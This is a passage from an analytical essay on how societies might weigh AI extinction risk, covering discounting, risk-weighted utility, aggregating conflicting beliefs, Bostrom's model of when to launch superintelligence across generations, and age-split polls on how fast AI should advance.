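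Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's perspective, from which births don't fully make up for deaths because a child inherits only about half of a parent's genes. They represent this loss by raising 1 + b to a power α between 0 and 1. The table illustrates their formulas with the total value of an endless stream of one unit of utility per period, assuming a constant population and α = 1/2.

| Perspective | Both risks at 1% | Individual risk rises to 2% | Extinction risk rises to 2% |
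|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Family line | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Gene | 67 | 50 | 40 |

People who care about their descendants therefore have a reason to fear extinction more than an equal risk to their own lives, even if they don't value humanity in the abstract. But this reason depends on regarding new people as replacements for those who die, which a parent who loses a child is unlikely to do.

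Natural selection may have given people a similar attitude, according to an argument Growiec and Prettner take from Robson and Samuelson. Suppose, ignoring sexual reproduction, that each member of a lineage has an even chance of leaving one surviving child or three. If the lineage is large and its members' luck is independent, the lineage doubles every generation and grows about 1,000-fold in ten. If everyone has good or bad luck together, five good generations and five bad ones multiply it by only 243. If the bad result were no children instead of one, one bad generation would end the lineage.

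This might explain an instinctive fear of extinction, although the surveys reviewed by Rheinberger and Treich show little general aversion to shared risks. It is also not a moral argument, because natural selection favours traits that spread genes, and a planner may have good reasons to care about something else.

The paradox in the paper's title is that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they value the future less, which reduces their incentive to invest in preventing extinction. In the family-line model, permanently reducing the extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points raises the value of the future from 100 to 111 if the risk is 1% per period, but only from 50 to 52.6 if the risk is 2%. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies neglect extinction risks, but they don't test the idea against actual behaviour. They also recognise an exception when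 people believe a measure will substantially reduce the danger, because the future then becomes worth more again.

The paradox applies to a continuing risk, not to a single gamble on AI. If the future is worth 100 after a successful launch, removing a 1% launch risk is worth 1 and removing a 10% risk is worth 10. Other dangers still matter because they reduce the value of the future that a safe launch would protect.

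In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner suggest that a planner who is especially averse to extinction would simply have a higher discount rate. But a higher discount rate also lowers the value placed on the future that extinction would destroy, so it can make the planner accept more risk in a one-off gamble. With γ at 1.5, for example, it raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction. A planner who wants to be more cautious about ending humanity should instead count extinction as a larger loss.

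## When people differ in their attitude to risk or in their beliefs

One person can be more cautious about extinction than another without considering it a larger loss, by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this because it builds on the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who assumed that people maximise expected utility (Mongin and Pivato, *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, 2018). In practice, people often choose differently, and they disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Either fact can lead everyone in a society to prefer an option that the society has good reason to reject.

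### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people may differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out her formula. If x₁ is the worst possible outcome and xₙ the best, the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pₖ) × (u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)), summed from k = 2 to n

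Here pₖ is the probability of getting xₖ or something better. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement, weighted by r(pₖ). The function r represents the person's risk attitude. It never falls as the probability rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

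Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes a choice between two medical treatments. The first costs the patient two years of life for certain, and the second has a 10% chance of costing 18 years. Suppose two patients value every year of life equally. One has r(p) = p and chooses the second treatment, because its expected cost is only 1.8 years. The other has r(p) = p², so the second treatment is worth −18 + 0.81 × 18, or about −3.4 years, and this patient chooses the first. The patients choose differently even though they agree about the facts and about how good each outcome would be.

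Unlike risk aversion (γ), this kind of caution has a large effect on small gambles. With r(p) = p², an even chance of winning $400 is worth only about $100, which would explain why someone might prefer a sure $150.

It also changes the break-even risk. A person with risk attitude r is indifferent about the AI when r(1 − δ) = U₀ / U₁. Buchak suggests that it is close to the limit of what is reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half, which means r(½) = 1/6. The curve r(p) = p^2.585 meets this condition. The table shows illustrative limits for two of the earlier cases.

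| Expected gain if AI succeeds | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | r(p) = p^2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the consumption (γ = 2, v = 6) | 7.7% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| 20 more years of life instead of 12 | 40% | 22.5% | 17.9% |

On these curves, even very cautious people accept more than a third of the risk that an expected-utility maximiser would. But Buchak's condition is about even odds, so it barely constrains how a reasonable person should treat a 1% chance of disaster. Someone could meet it while giving half the weight to the worst 1% of outcomes, and that person would accept a risk of only 0.15% for a doubling of consumption.

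Much of the evidence that people have such attitudes comes from choices like those the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one example, a ticket is drawn at random from 100 numbered tickets. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble that pays $1 million on tickets 1–89, $5 million on tickets 90–99 and nothing on ticket 100. If tickets 1–89 instead pay nothing under either option, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the 10% chance of $5 million. Expected utility can't explain the switch, because the change affects both options equally. Buchak's formula can, because ticket 100 removes the certainty of winning in the first choice but only lowers the chance of winning from 11% to 10% in the second. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews this and other evidence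 and concludes that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations.

### When everyone prefers the option that will turn out worse

If reasonable people can have different attitudes to risk, it seems right to respect those attitudes. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020) that doing so can conflict with choosing the better outcome. As Cibinel summarises the dilemma in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), we must sometimes choose either an act that everyone likes less than another or an act that is sure to turn out worse than another.

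For example, Cara is cautious and has r(p) = p², while Dan likes risk and has r(p) = √p. A coin toss determines how well off each will be.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Cara 5, Dan 10 | Cara 5, Dan 0 |
| Y | Cara 10.1, Dan 5.1 | Cara 0.1, Dan 5.1 |

The argument has three steps:

1. Cara and Dan both prefer X. Cara values X at 5 and Y at 2.6, while Dan values X at 7.1 and Y at 5.1. If we respect their preferences, we should choose X.
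2. Y will turn out better however the coin lands. After heads, X leaves one person with 5 and the other with 10, while Y leaves one with 5.1 and the other with 10.1. After tails, the levels are 0 and 5 under X, and 0.1 and 5.1 under Y. It shouldn't matter which of the two people is at which level.
3. If one option is sure to turn out better than another, we should choose it. We should therefore choose Y.

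Cara and Dan agree about the probabilities, and X is no more equal than Y. Thoma notes that the conflict arises even where the standard arguments against unanimity don't apply, as those arguments rely on inequality between the eventual winners and losers.

Even people with the same attitude to risk can all prefer one option to another that differs only in who gets which amount. Mogensen describes two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make the choices that Allais described in a lottery with 100 tickets. The first option gives Afryea $1 million for sure and gives Beom-seok $5 million on tickets 90–99 and nothing otherwise. The second gives Afryea $5 million on tickets 90–99, nothing on ticket 100 and $1 million on the rest, and gives Beom-seok $1 million on tickets 90–100 and nothing otherwise. Both prefer the first option, although the two options pay out the same pair of amounts whichever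 ticket is drawn.

Extinction alone can't produce this conflict, because if everyone always shares the same fate, an option that is sure to turn out better is better for each person whatever happens, and nobody will prefer the alternative. The conflict arises over the gains from a successful AI, because different people may benefit in different scenarios. Trade would resolve it in some cases. If Cara and Dan could swap prospects before the coin toss, they could choose Y, and both would be better off than under X. People can trade shares in AI companies this way, but they can't easily trade their jobs or their health.

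### Replies to Blessenohl

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would give up unanimity. He recommends combining people's risk attitudes into one and applying it to total well-being. He points out that a planner who wants to do the most good may have to override a unanimous preference anyway when people disagree about the probabilities. Mogensen objects that this defeats the purpose of respecting people's risk attitudes. If Afryea and Beom-seok both want the first option, choosing the second shows neither of them much respect. Pettigrew replies that we need to justify to them only the risk attitude we use, not the choice itself. But their total winnings are the same under both options, so any risk attitude would permit either choice. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy them.

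Mogensen would instead add up each person's own risk-weighted expected utility. This respects unanimity, but he accepts that it is incompatible with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters morally.

In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) questions the second step. Suppose one medicine will fully cure one of two patients, chosen by a coin toss, and another will partly cure both. Respecting the patients' wishes means choosing the first medicine if both like risk and the second if both dislike it, even though their attitude to risk doesn't change the levels of health each medicine could produce. Cibinel concludes that how good an outcome is must depend on more than people's well-being, and may depend on which risks they wanted to take. In his earlier article, he proposed a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma based on the complaints people could make about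 a choice.

Cibinel acknowledges a drawback to this solution. He proves that any such theory must either neglect well-being in an important way or give some people's well-being priority over others' because of their risk attitudes, even when no risk is involved. In the second case, a hospital might have to consider two patients' attitudes to risk before deciding whose broken leg to treat first, which would be odd. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a similar problem for judging how well off a single person is. No criterion can at once be rational, respect the person's preferences and ignore their risk attitude when there is no risk.

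Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts from two other plausible demands: society should respect unanimous preferences, and it should become more risk-averse if its members do. He shows that, if people's preferences over riskless outcomes are held fixed, society's ranking of risks must then always match that of one individual. It is hard to see who that individual should be for a risk of extinction.

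### Whose attitude should guide a choice for others

A doctor who knows how a patient feels about risk can choose as the patient would, but a government that sets one extinction risk for millions of people can't follow all of their attitudes. Thoma cites a proposal by Scharding that public risks are justifiable if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept them. Pettigrew would give cautious people more weight in the average. Suppose AI would double everyone's consumption, and half the population has r(p) = p while the other half has r(p) = p². The first half would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.7%, and the second up to 3.9%. Weighting the two halves equally gives a combined limit of 5.2%, and giving the cautious half three quarters of the weight lowers it to 4.5%.

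Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that when we don't know a person's risk attitude, we should default to the most cautious one that is still reasonable, because then nobody could fairly complain that we took too much risk on their behalf. On the curve used above, this would limit the acceptable risk to about 3% for a doubling of consumption. The default would often apply to AI, since few people have ever said how they weigh a small chance of extinction.

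Thoma points out that Buchak doesn't explain why a choice can be too risky for someone but never too cautious. Someone with an incurable disease could reasonably complain if caution delayed a cure. Thoma also cites Hecht's argument that risk-seeking choices for others can be permissible if they offer a chance of a minimally decent life, which could apply to very poor people. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance*, objects that Buchak's way of deriving principles of justice from cautious choices leads to decisions that everyone likes less than an alternative and to decisions that guarantee worse distributions.

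How people choose for others offers little guidance. Thoma reports a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu in which people's predictions of what others would choose were largely unrelated to what they chose on those people's behalf. In some situations people were more cautious when choosing for others, and in some they were less cautious.

Thoma thinks that whether we should respect people's risk attitudes depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose a doctor gives a cautious patient the riskier treatment and it works perfectly. The doctor has still deprived her of something she valued if she cares about safety for its own sake. But if her caution is only a way to get more years of life, she has everything she wanted, and the case for following it is much weaker. Thoma compares this kind of caution to a habit of always picking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody has a duty to respect.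 Exposure to a risk of death seems more important than a choice of lettuce, but Thoma is right that we can't assume every argument for respecting people's goals also applies to their risk attitudes.

Caution can also lower the value placed on humanity's survival. Buchak argues that we should be very cautious when our choices mainly affect future people, because we don't know their risk attitudes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, observes that survival is itself a gamble, since a long future could contain vast happiness or vast misery. Suppose survival has a 70% chance of producing a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of producing one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, so a planner this cautious would prefer extinction.

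The same caution that lowers a person's break-even risk could therefore make a planner more willing to accept extinction. Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, a later version of the argument. Many readers will take the result as evidence against the premises. Mogensen argues that respect for risk attitudes can't support the result, because someone who might never exist has no level of well-being in outcomes where they don't exist. We therefore can't calculate that person's risk-weighted expected utility, which we would need to do to respect their attitude.

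Some philosophers think only expected-utility maximisers are rational. If they are right, no reasonable person has a risk function r for us to respect. Pettigrew himself once defended this view, as did Rachael Briggs, and Buchak answers both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) argue that her theory may not even explain Allais's choices. When they describe the gambles as parts of a person's whole life, her model can produce risk-seeking preferences.

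But requiring everyone to maximise expected utility doesn't remove Blessenohl's conflict. If Cara's utility were the square root of her well-being and Dan's were the square of his, both could maximise expected utility and would still prefer X. As Cibinel explains, the conflict disappears only if utility equals well-being, which requires everyone to be neutral about risks to their well-being. Neutrality is a simple rule for a planner who needs one for everybody, but many reasonable people would reject it.

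### Agreement based on conflicting beliefs

Respecting unanimity can also go wrong when people differ in their beliefs. Suppose the owner of an AI company and one of its workers are deciding whether to support a new system. They agree that it has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each is confident that they will be the one who benefits if it succeeds. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

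| Outcome | Owner's gain | Worker's gain | Owner's probability | Worker's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −100 | −100 | 2% | 2% |
| Success that favours the owner | +10 | −10 | 90% | 8% |
| Success that favours the worker | −10 | +10 | 8% | 90% |

The owner expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 6.2. The worker expects the same, so both approve. Yet success only moves 10 from one to the other, and in a catastrophe they lose 200 between them. If they shared any one set of probabilities with a 2% chance of catastrophe, their combined expected gain would be −4, and at least one of them would object.

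The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", because people agree on a choice for reasons that can't all be right. Two football fans who bet against each other also agree to the bet for conflicting reasons, but their bet doesn't endanger anyone's life.

People disagree about who will gain from AI. Koçak and colleagues compare the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with those of the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated and whether the labour market will correct itself without government action. They also differ on values, including whether the transition would be worth the loss of stability.

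### Why no single set of beliefs works

A planner who wants one set of probabilities for society must reconcile the owner's beliefs with the worker's. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied methods that combine group members' probabilities separately from their utilities. They showed that, under some mild further conditions, no such method can always respect unanimous preferences unless it gives one member special control. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, a planner who maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must copy one person's preferences. Under a slightly stronger unanimity principle, even copying one person's preferences fails to respect unanimity.

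To see why, suppose a policy would affect only the owner, who would gain 1 if success favours him and lose 5 otherwise. He puts the probability of the good outcome at 90%, so he expects to gain 0.4 and wants the policy, and the worker doesn't mind. To respect their wishes in every case like this, the planner must use the owner's probability. For policies that affect only the worker, the planner must use the worker's probability of 8% for the same event. No single set of probabilities can do both, so the planner has to ignore one of the two people or sometimes override a choice that nobody opposes.

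A planner could instead evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs and add up the results. This respects unanimity, but it gives the AI system a score of +12.4, even though the two people's combined gain can never exceed zero.

### Requiring agreement on beliefs first

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a solution in which a unanimous preference binds the planner only when people agree on the probabilities that matter for it. They give the example of two gentlemen who both want a duel because each expects to win. In their view, society has no reason to endorse that choice. They show that, under this condition, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities.

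This planner would reject the AI system. With equal weights, each kind of success has a probability of 49%, and the combined expected gain is −4. Different weights would give the same total, because the owner and the worker agree about the catastrophe and their combined gain is the same under either kind of success.

A less demanding test requires only that there be some single set of probabilities under which everyone would gain. The AI system fails this test too. But it would pass if the favoured person gained 20 instead of 10, because both people would expect to gain 2.9 when each kind of success had a probability of 49%. This would be true even if the two never agreed on who was likely to benefit.

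Spurious unanimity arises only when people's interests conflict as well as their beliefs. If the owner and the worker had the same gains and losses in every outcome, and both expected to benefit, they would also expect to benefit under an average of their beliefs. Unanimous support for an AI is therefore more convincing if everyone will share its gains.

When experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, the average depends heavily on the weight each expert gets. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 95%, close to the extremes of the published estimates. With equal weights, the average is 47.5%. If 99 experts give the lower figure and one gives the higher, the average is still 0.96%, almost all of it from one person's estimate. A planner who accepts a risk of at most 2% would go ahead only if the higher estimate had less than about 2% of the weight. The theorem doesn't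 determine these weights, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will end up arguing about whom to count as an expert.

More discussion may not settle disagreements about the probabilities. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project brought together AI experts with opposing views for months of structured discussion, but their views converged little. A rule that requires agreement on the probabilities could therefore delay a decision for a very long time.

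Averaging can also lose information. Suppose one expert estimates a 2% risk that AI will escape human control and ignores misuse, while another estimates a 2% risk of catastrophic misuse and ignores loss of control. Both put the total risk at 2%, so the average is also 2%. But if each is right about the danger they studied, and the two dangers are independent, the total risk is nearly 4%. Before averaging experts' estimates, a planner should find out which dangers each has considered.

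## Older and younger people and the pace of AI

An 80-year-old and a 30-year-old can agree about how dangerous AI is and still want it at different times because of their ages. If a successful AI could cure the diseases of old age, both would have a strong reason to want it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people can die of other causes while they wait, and the 80-year-old is about 50 times as likely as the 30-year-old to die in the coming year.

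### A simple rule for when to launch

Suppose life after a successful launch would be so long and so good that life before it hardly matters in comparison. Each person should then prefer the launch date that gives them the best chance of living to see the post-AI world. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching now, r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk, and m the person's yearly mortality from ordinary causes.

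A short delay lowers the risk of catastrophe at a rate of r × p. But the person may die during the delay, at a rate of m, and this costs them the post-AI life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. So the person should keep waiting as long as

r × p > m × (1 − p)

and should want the launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = m / (m + r)

The table applies this rule to four people, with a starting risk of 50% and an r of 10%. The rule and all the numbers are illustrative.

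| Person | Yearly mortality | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait | Wait if mortality doubles every nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill patient | 50% | 83% | None | None |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 33% | 4 years | 3 years |
| 60-year-old | 1% | 9% | 17 years | 10 years |
| 30-year-old | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 22 years |

The fourth column assumes that a person's mortality never changes. Economists call this "perpetual youth", and Growiec and Prettner describe the best-known model based on it as elegant but not fully realistic. The assumption overstates how long young people should wait, because in 39 years the 30-year-old will be 69 and much more likely to die. If mortality doubles every nine years, which roughly fits the ages in the table, she should want the launch after 22 years, at a risk of about 5%.

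Biologists use a similar rule to explain when organisms start to reproduce. According to *Why wait?* (2026), an organism should delay maturity while the proportional growth rate of its fertility exceeds its mortality rate plus the population's growth rate. In the AI case, the chance of a successful launch corresponds to fertility.

The next table shows what each launch date would mean for the 80-year-old and the 30-year-old, with rising mortality.

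| Launch after | Risk at launch | 80-year-old's chance of reaching the post-AI world | 30-year-old's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 53% | 63% |
| 7 years | 25% | 47% | 74% |
| 22 years | 6% | 5% | 89% |

If the launch happens on the 30-year-old's preferred date, the 80-year-old will almost certainly die before it. Launching on the 80-year-old's preferred date would cut the 30-year-old's chance from 89% to 63%, a serious but smaller loss. A planner who maximized the sum of the two chances would launch after about seven years, much closer to the older person's date. With three 30-year-olds for every 80-year-old, the planner would wait about 13 years.

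### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it isn't safe for people alive today either. He counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

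His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

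(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any extinction risk below 97%.

In this model, age hardly affects the acceptable risk if AI would add 1,400 years to each life. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain from the launch at any risk below 99%, and a 30-year-old with 50 years left at any risk below 96%. If AI would add only 20 years, the limits would be much further apart, at 69% and 29%. With the larger gain, people of different ages disagree mainly about how long to wait.

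Bostrom's timing model takes this into account. He assumes that mortality is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ afterwards, and that safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate r. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is almost the same as the simple rule when m₁ is tiny. For the average person, m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%. If r is 10%, the formula gives a launch risk of 19%, and risk takes about nine years to fall to that level from 50%.

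Faster safety progress can mean a longer wait. If the rate of progress, r, were only 1%, the average person would do best to launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. At 200%, the risk would fall so quickly that the wait would be just under two years. Bostrom finds the longest waits between these extremes, when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

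He then adds other considerations:

- **Discounting.** If people care less about later years, a very long life loses some of its appeal, so they should wait longer. A discount rate of 3% a year lowers the launch risk in the last example from 19% to 16%. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatient people will want it sooner.
- **Diminishing value of extra years.** Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, which he takes from health economics. Applied directly to the length of people's lives, this lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%.
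- **Uneven safety progress.** Researchers may learn most about making a powerful AI safe once they have one to study. Bostrom therefore tends to favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Rapid safety progress before deployment would also reduce the conflict between generations. If r were 200% during the pause, the 80-year-old would want to wait about a year and a half and the 30-year-old a little over three years, compared with three and 22 years if r were 10%. They could probably agree on a short pause, even if they would never agree to a long one.

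Better ordinary medicine would make the best date for superintelligence later. Bostrom notes that if we expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AI, since most of us would still be alive. He tests how lower mortality would change the best date but doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. That likelihood matters most to young people, who have decades in which a breakthrough might happen without superintelligence.

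### Who counts as worse off?

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are sick, old or poor have less to lose and often can't wait. But whether older people are worse off than younger people depends on how we count their years, and he considers four possibilities.

| What makes a person worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
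|---|---|---|
| Few years left to live | Older people | Earlier |
| Few years lived so far | Younger people | Later |
| A short life in total | Mostly older people in rich countries, unclear in poor ones | Earlier in rich countries |
| Dying before about 70 | Younger people | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second approach with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived less time so far, when both will have equally short lives without it.

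The third approach treats the two patients equally. It favours older people in rich countries because today's children may benefit from many more decades of medical progress. Bostrom suggests that if life expectancy keeps rising at recent rates, people now aged around 80 will have the shortest total lives. People aged 100 have already lived longer than most newborns will. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the comparison.

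In the example above, whom the planner favours has a moderate effect on the launch date. A planner who counts the 80-year-old and the 30-year-old equally launches after seven years. Counting the 80-year-old's chance twice moves the launch to year five, and counting the 30-year-old's chance twice moves it to year ten.

The fourth approach, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, has a much larger effect. It treats a life as full after about 70 years, with little value in adding more. If all that matters is reaching 70, the 80-year-old has nothing left to gain, so the planner follows the 30-year-old's wishes and launches after 22 years. An early launch might also deprive young people of the years that older people have already had.

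This resembles the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which Bostrom traces to John Harris and Alan Williams. On that view, someone who dies before reaching a normal age has missed a fair share of life, so doctors should give priority to people who would otherwise die young. But Bostrom notes that if most people lived to 500, dying at 80 would be unfair on the fair innings view and still only a small loss on the full cup view.

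Bostrom thinks the full cup view seems attractive because old age often brings illness, pain and loneliness, which AI might cure. Even today, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. Over two-thirds would give up no more than a month.

Bostrom's reply is a good reason to think that years after 70 can be valuable, but it doesn't refute the fair innings view. Even if the 80-year-old has as much to gain as the 30-year-old, it could still be unfair to ask the 30-year-old to accept a 37% risk of dying so that the 80-year-old can have a second lifetime. Someone who cares about this kind of fairness could therefore accept Bostrom's reply and still prefer a later launch.

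### Families and future generations

Few people care only about their own survival. An 80-year-old who would want to wait three years for his own sake would want to wait about seven if he cared equally about his 30-year-old granddaughter. She would want to wait 22 years for her own sake, but also about seven if she cared equally about him, so they would no longer disagree. Bostrom concludes that concern for children and concern for parents may roughly cancel out. A grandfather who cared equally about himself and three grandchildren would want to wait about 13 years.

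Concern for people who aren't born yet does not cancel out in this way. They can't die while they wait, so a delay harms them very little unless something else destroys humanity first. The simple rule can be applied to humanity as a whole if m is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.01% and r is 10%, the launch should wait until the danger from AI has fallen to 0.1%.

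One of the main objections in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, is that Bostrom's analysis leaves out people's concern for future generations, which Häggström shares. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Half the respondents in Noetel's Australian survey refused a similar gamble, which supports Häggström's doubt.

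Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown his conclusions by presenting them as the results of one ethical perspective. Bostrom does state this restriction in his introduction and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But someone who reads only the surgery analogy could easily miss how much the conclusions depend on counting only existing people.

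### Would the same calculation justify killing most people?

In a footnote, Bostrom adds that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Critics respond with the example of a government that could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, more than the 40 years people have now. In the simplest model, this plan scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would consider the plan monstrous, and the critics argue that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave no survivors to continue humanity.

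Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure means only that launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the years are distributed and whether extra years lose value. He also suggests that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. Even if everyone had the same chance of survival, the killings would produce extremely unequal outcomes.

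The last point fits Fleurbaey's ex post rule. With square roots, killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years is only as good as giving everyone 1.3 years, because the outcome is so unequal. The shared gamble is still as good as giving everyone 42 years. A planner who dislikes inequality can therefore reject the killings but accept the gamble. But this reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

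### If AI brings wealth but not longer lives

Older people have a special interest in speed only if AI can extend life, or at least save them from illness. If AI makes people richer but leaves mortality unchanged, the years a person has left cancel out of the comparison between launching now and never launching. The break-even risk is then 1 − q₀/q₁ at every age, where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch. In the earlier example of doubled consumption with a γ of 2, the break-even risk is 7.7% whether a person is 30 or 80.

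If waiting is possible, older people still prefer an earlier date than younger people, because they have less time to enjoy the money. But they will no longer accept a high risk to get it. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(1 − q₀/q₁) × m / (m + r)

For an 80-year-old whose mortality stays at 5%, this is 2.6%. Getting down to that level from 50% would take about 30 years, so he would probably die before the launch he wanted. So the case for rushing on behalf of older people depends on how likely AI is to extend life and how soon new treatments would reach them. An AI that cured ageing 20 years after its launch would come too late for most people who are 80 today.

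### What polls show about age

Some polls have found that older people are more worried than younger people about AI's speed, the opposite of what we might expect if older people acted on the interests described above. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 91% of Baby Boomers in the 2025 Axios Harris poll preferred a slower and more careful approach to AI, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of Millennials. In January 2026, voters aged 65 and over were also more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

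Another Fox News poll, taken six weeks earlier, had the opposite result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes this December 2025 survey, in which voters under 30 were more likely to want a slower pace and voters over 65 were more likely to support forging ahead. Respondents were choosing between careful development and staying ahead of countries like China, so older voters may have been thinking about China rather than their own lifespans.

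Other polls from 2026 found either small differences or more concern among the young:

- In February, between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. The older group was also much more likely to be unsure, at 21% compared with 8%.
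- In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that their views "don't closely follow age or partisanship".
- In late September, 64% of 2,140 American adults said AI was developing too fast, as Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, gives the figures as 70% and 60%.
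- In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* adds that a third of all respondents saw a high risk of human extinction.

The more recent results fit the prediction slightly better, but expectations about jobs may explain them just as well. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Americans aged 65 and over are slightly less likely to expect this, and many of them have retired. In the CBS News poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

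The prediction also doesn't easily explain why so many older people want AI to slow down. If Pointer's figure is right, 60% of Americans aged 60 and over think AI is developing too fast. They may not believe AI will extend their lives, or they may care more about their grandchildren. Bostrom says people's stated preferences need not match their interests, because they may have different beliefs about the risks, care about others or misunderstand what is good for them. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test by asking whether AI is moving too fast. A better survey would describe the same extinction risk and the same extra years of life to people of different ages, and ask how long they would wait.

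### Votes and generations

Children can't vote, and older adults in many countries vote more often than younger ones. If people voted according to the simple rule, both facts would bring the launch forward. Suppose the median age in a country is 39 for the whole population, 48 for adults and 53 for voters. With rising mortality and the same starting risk of 50%, the median person would wait 19 years, the median adult 15 years and the median voter 13 years. The risk at launch would be about 8%, 11% and 14%, respectively.

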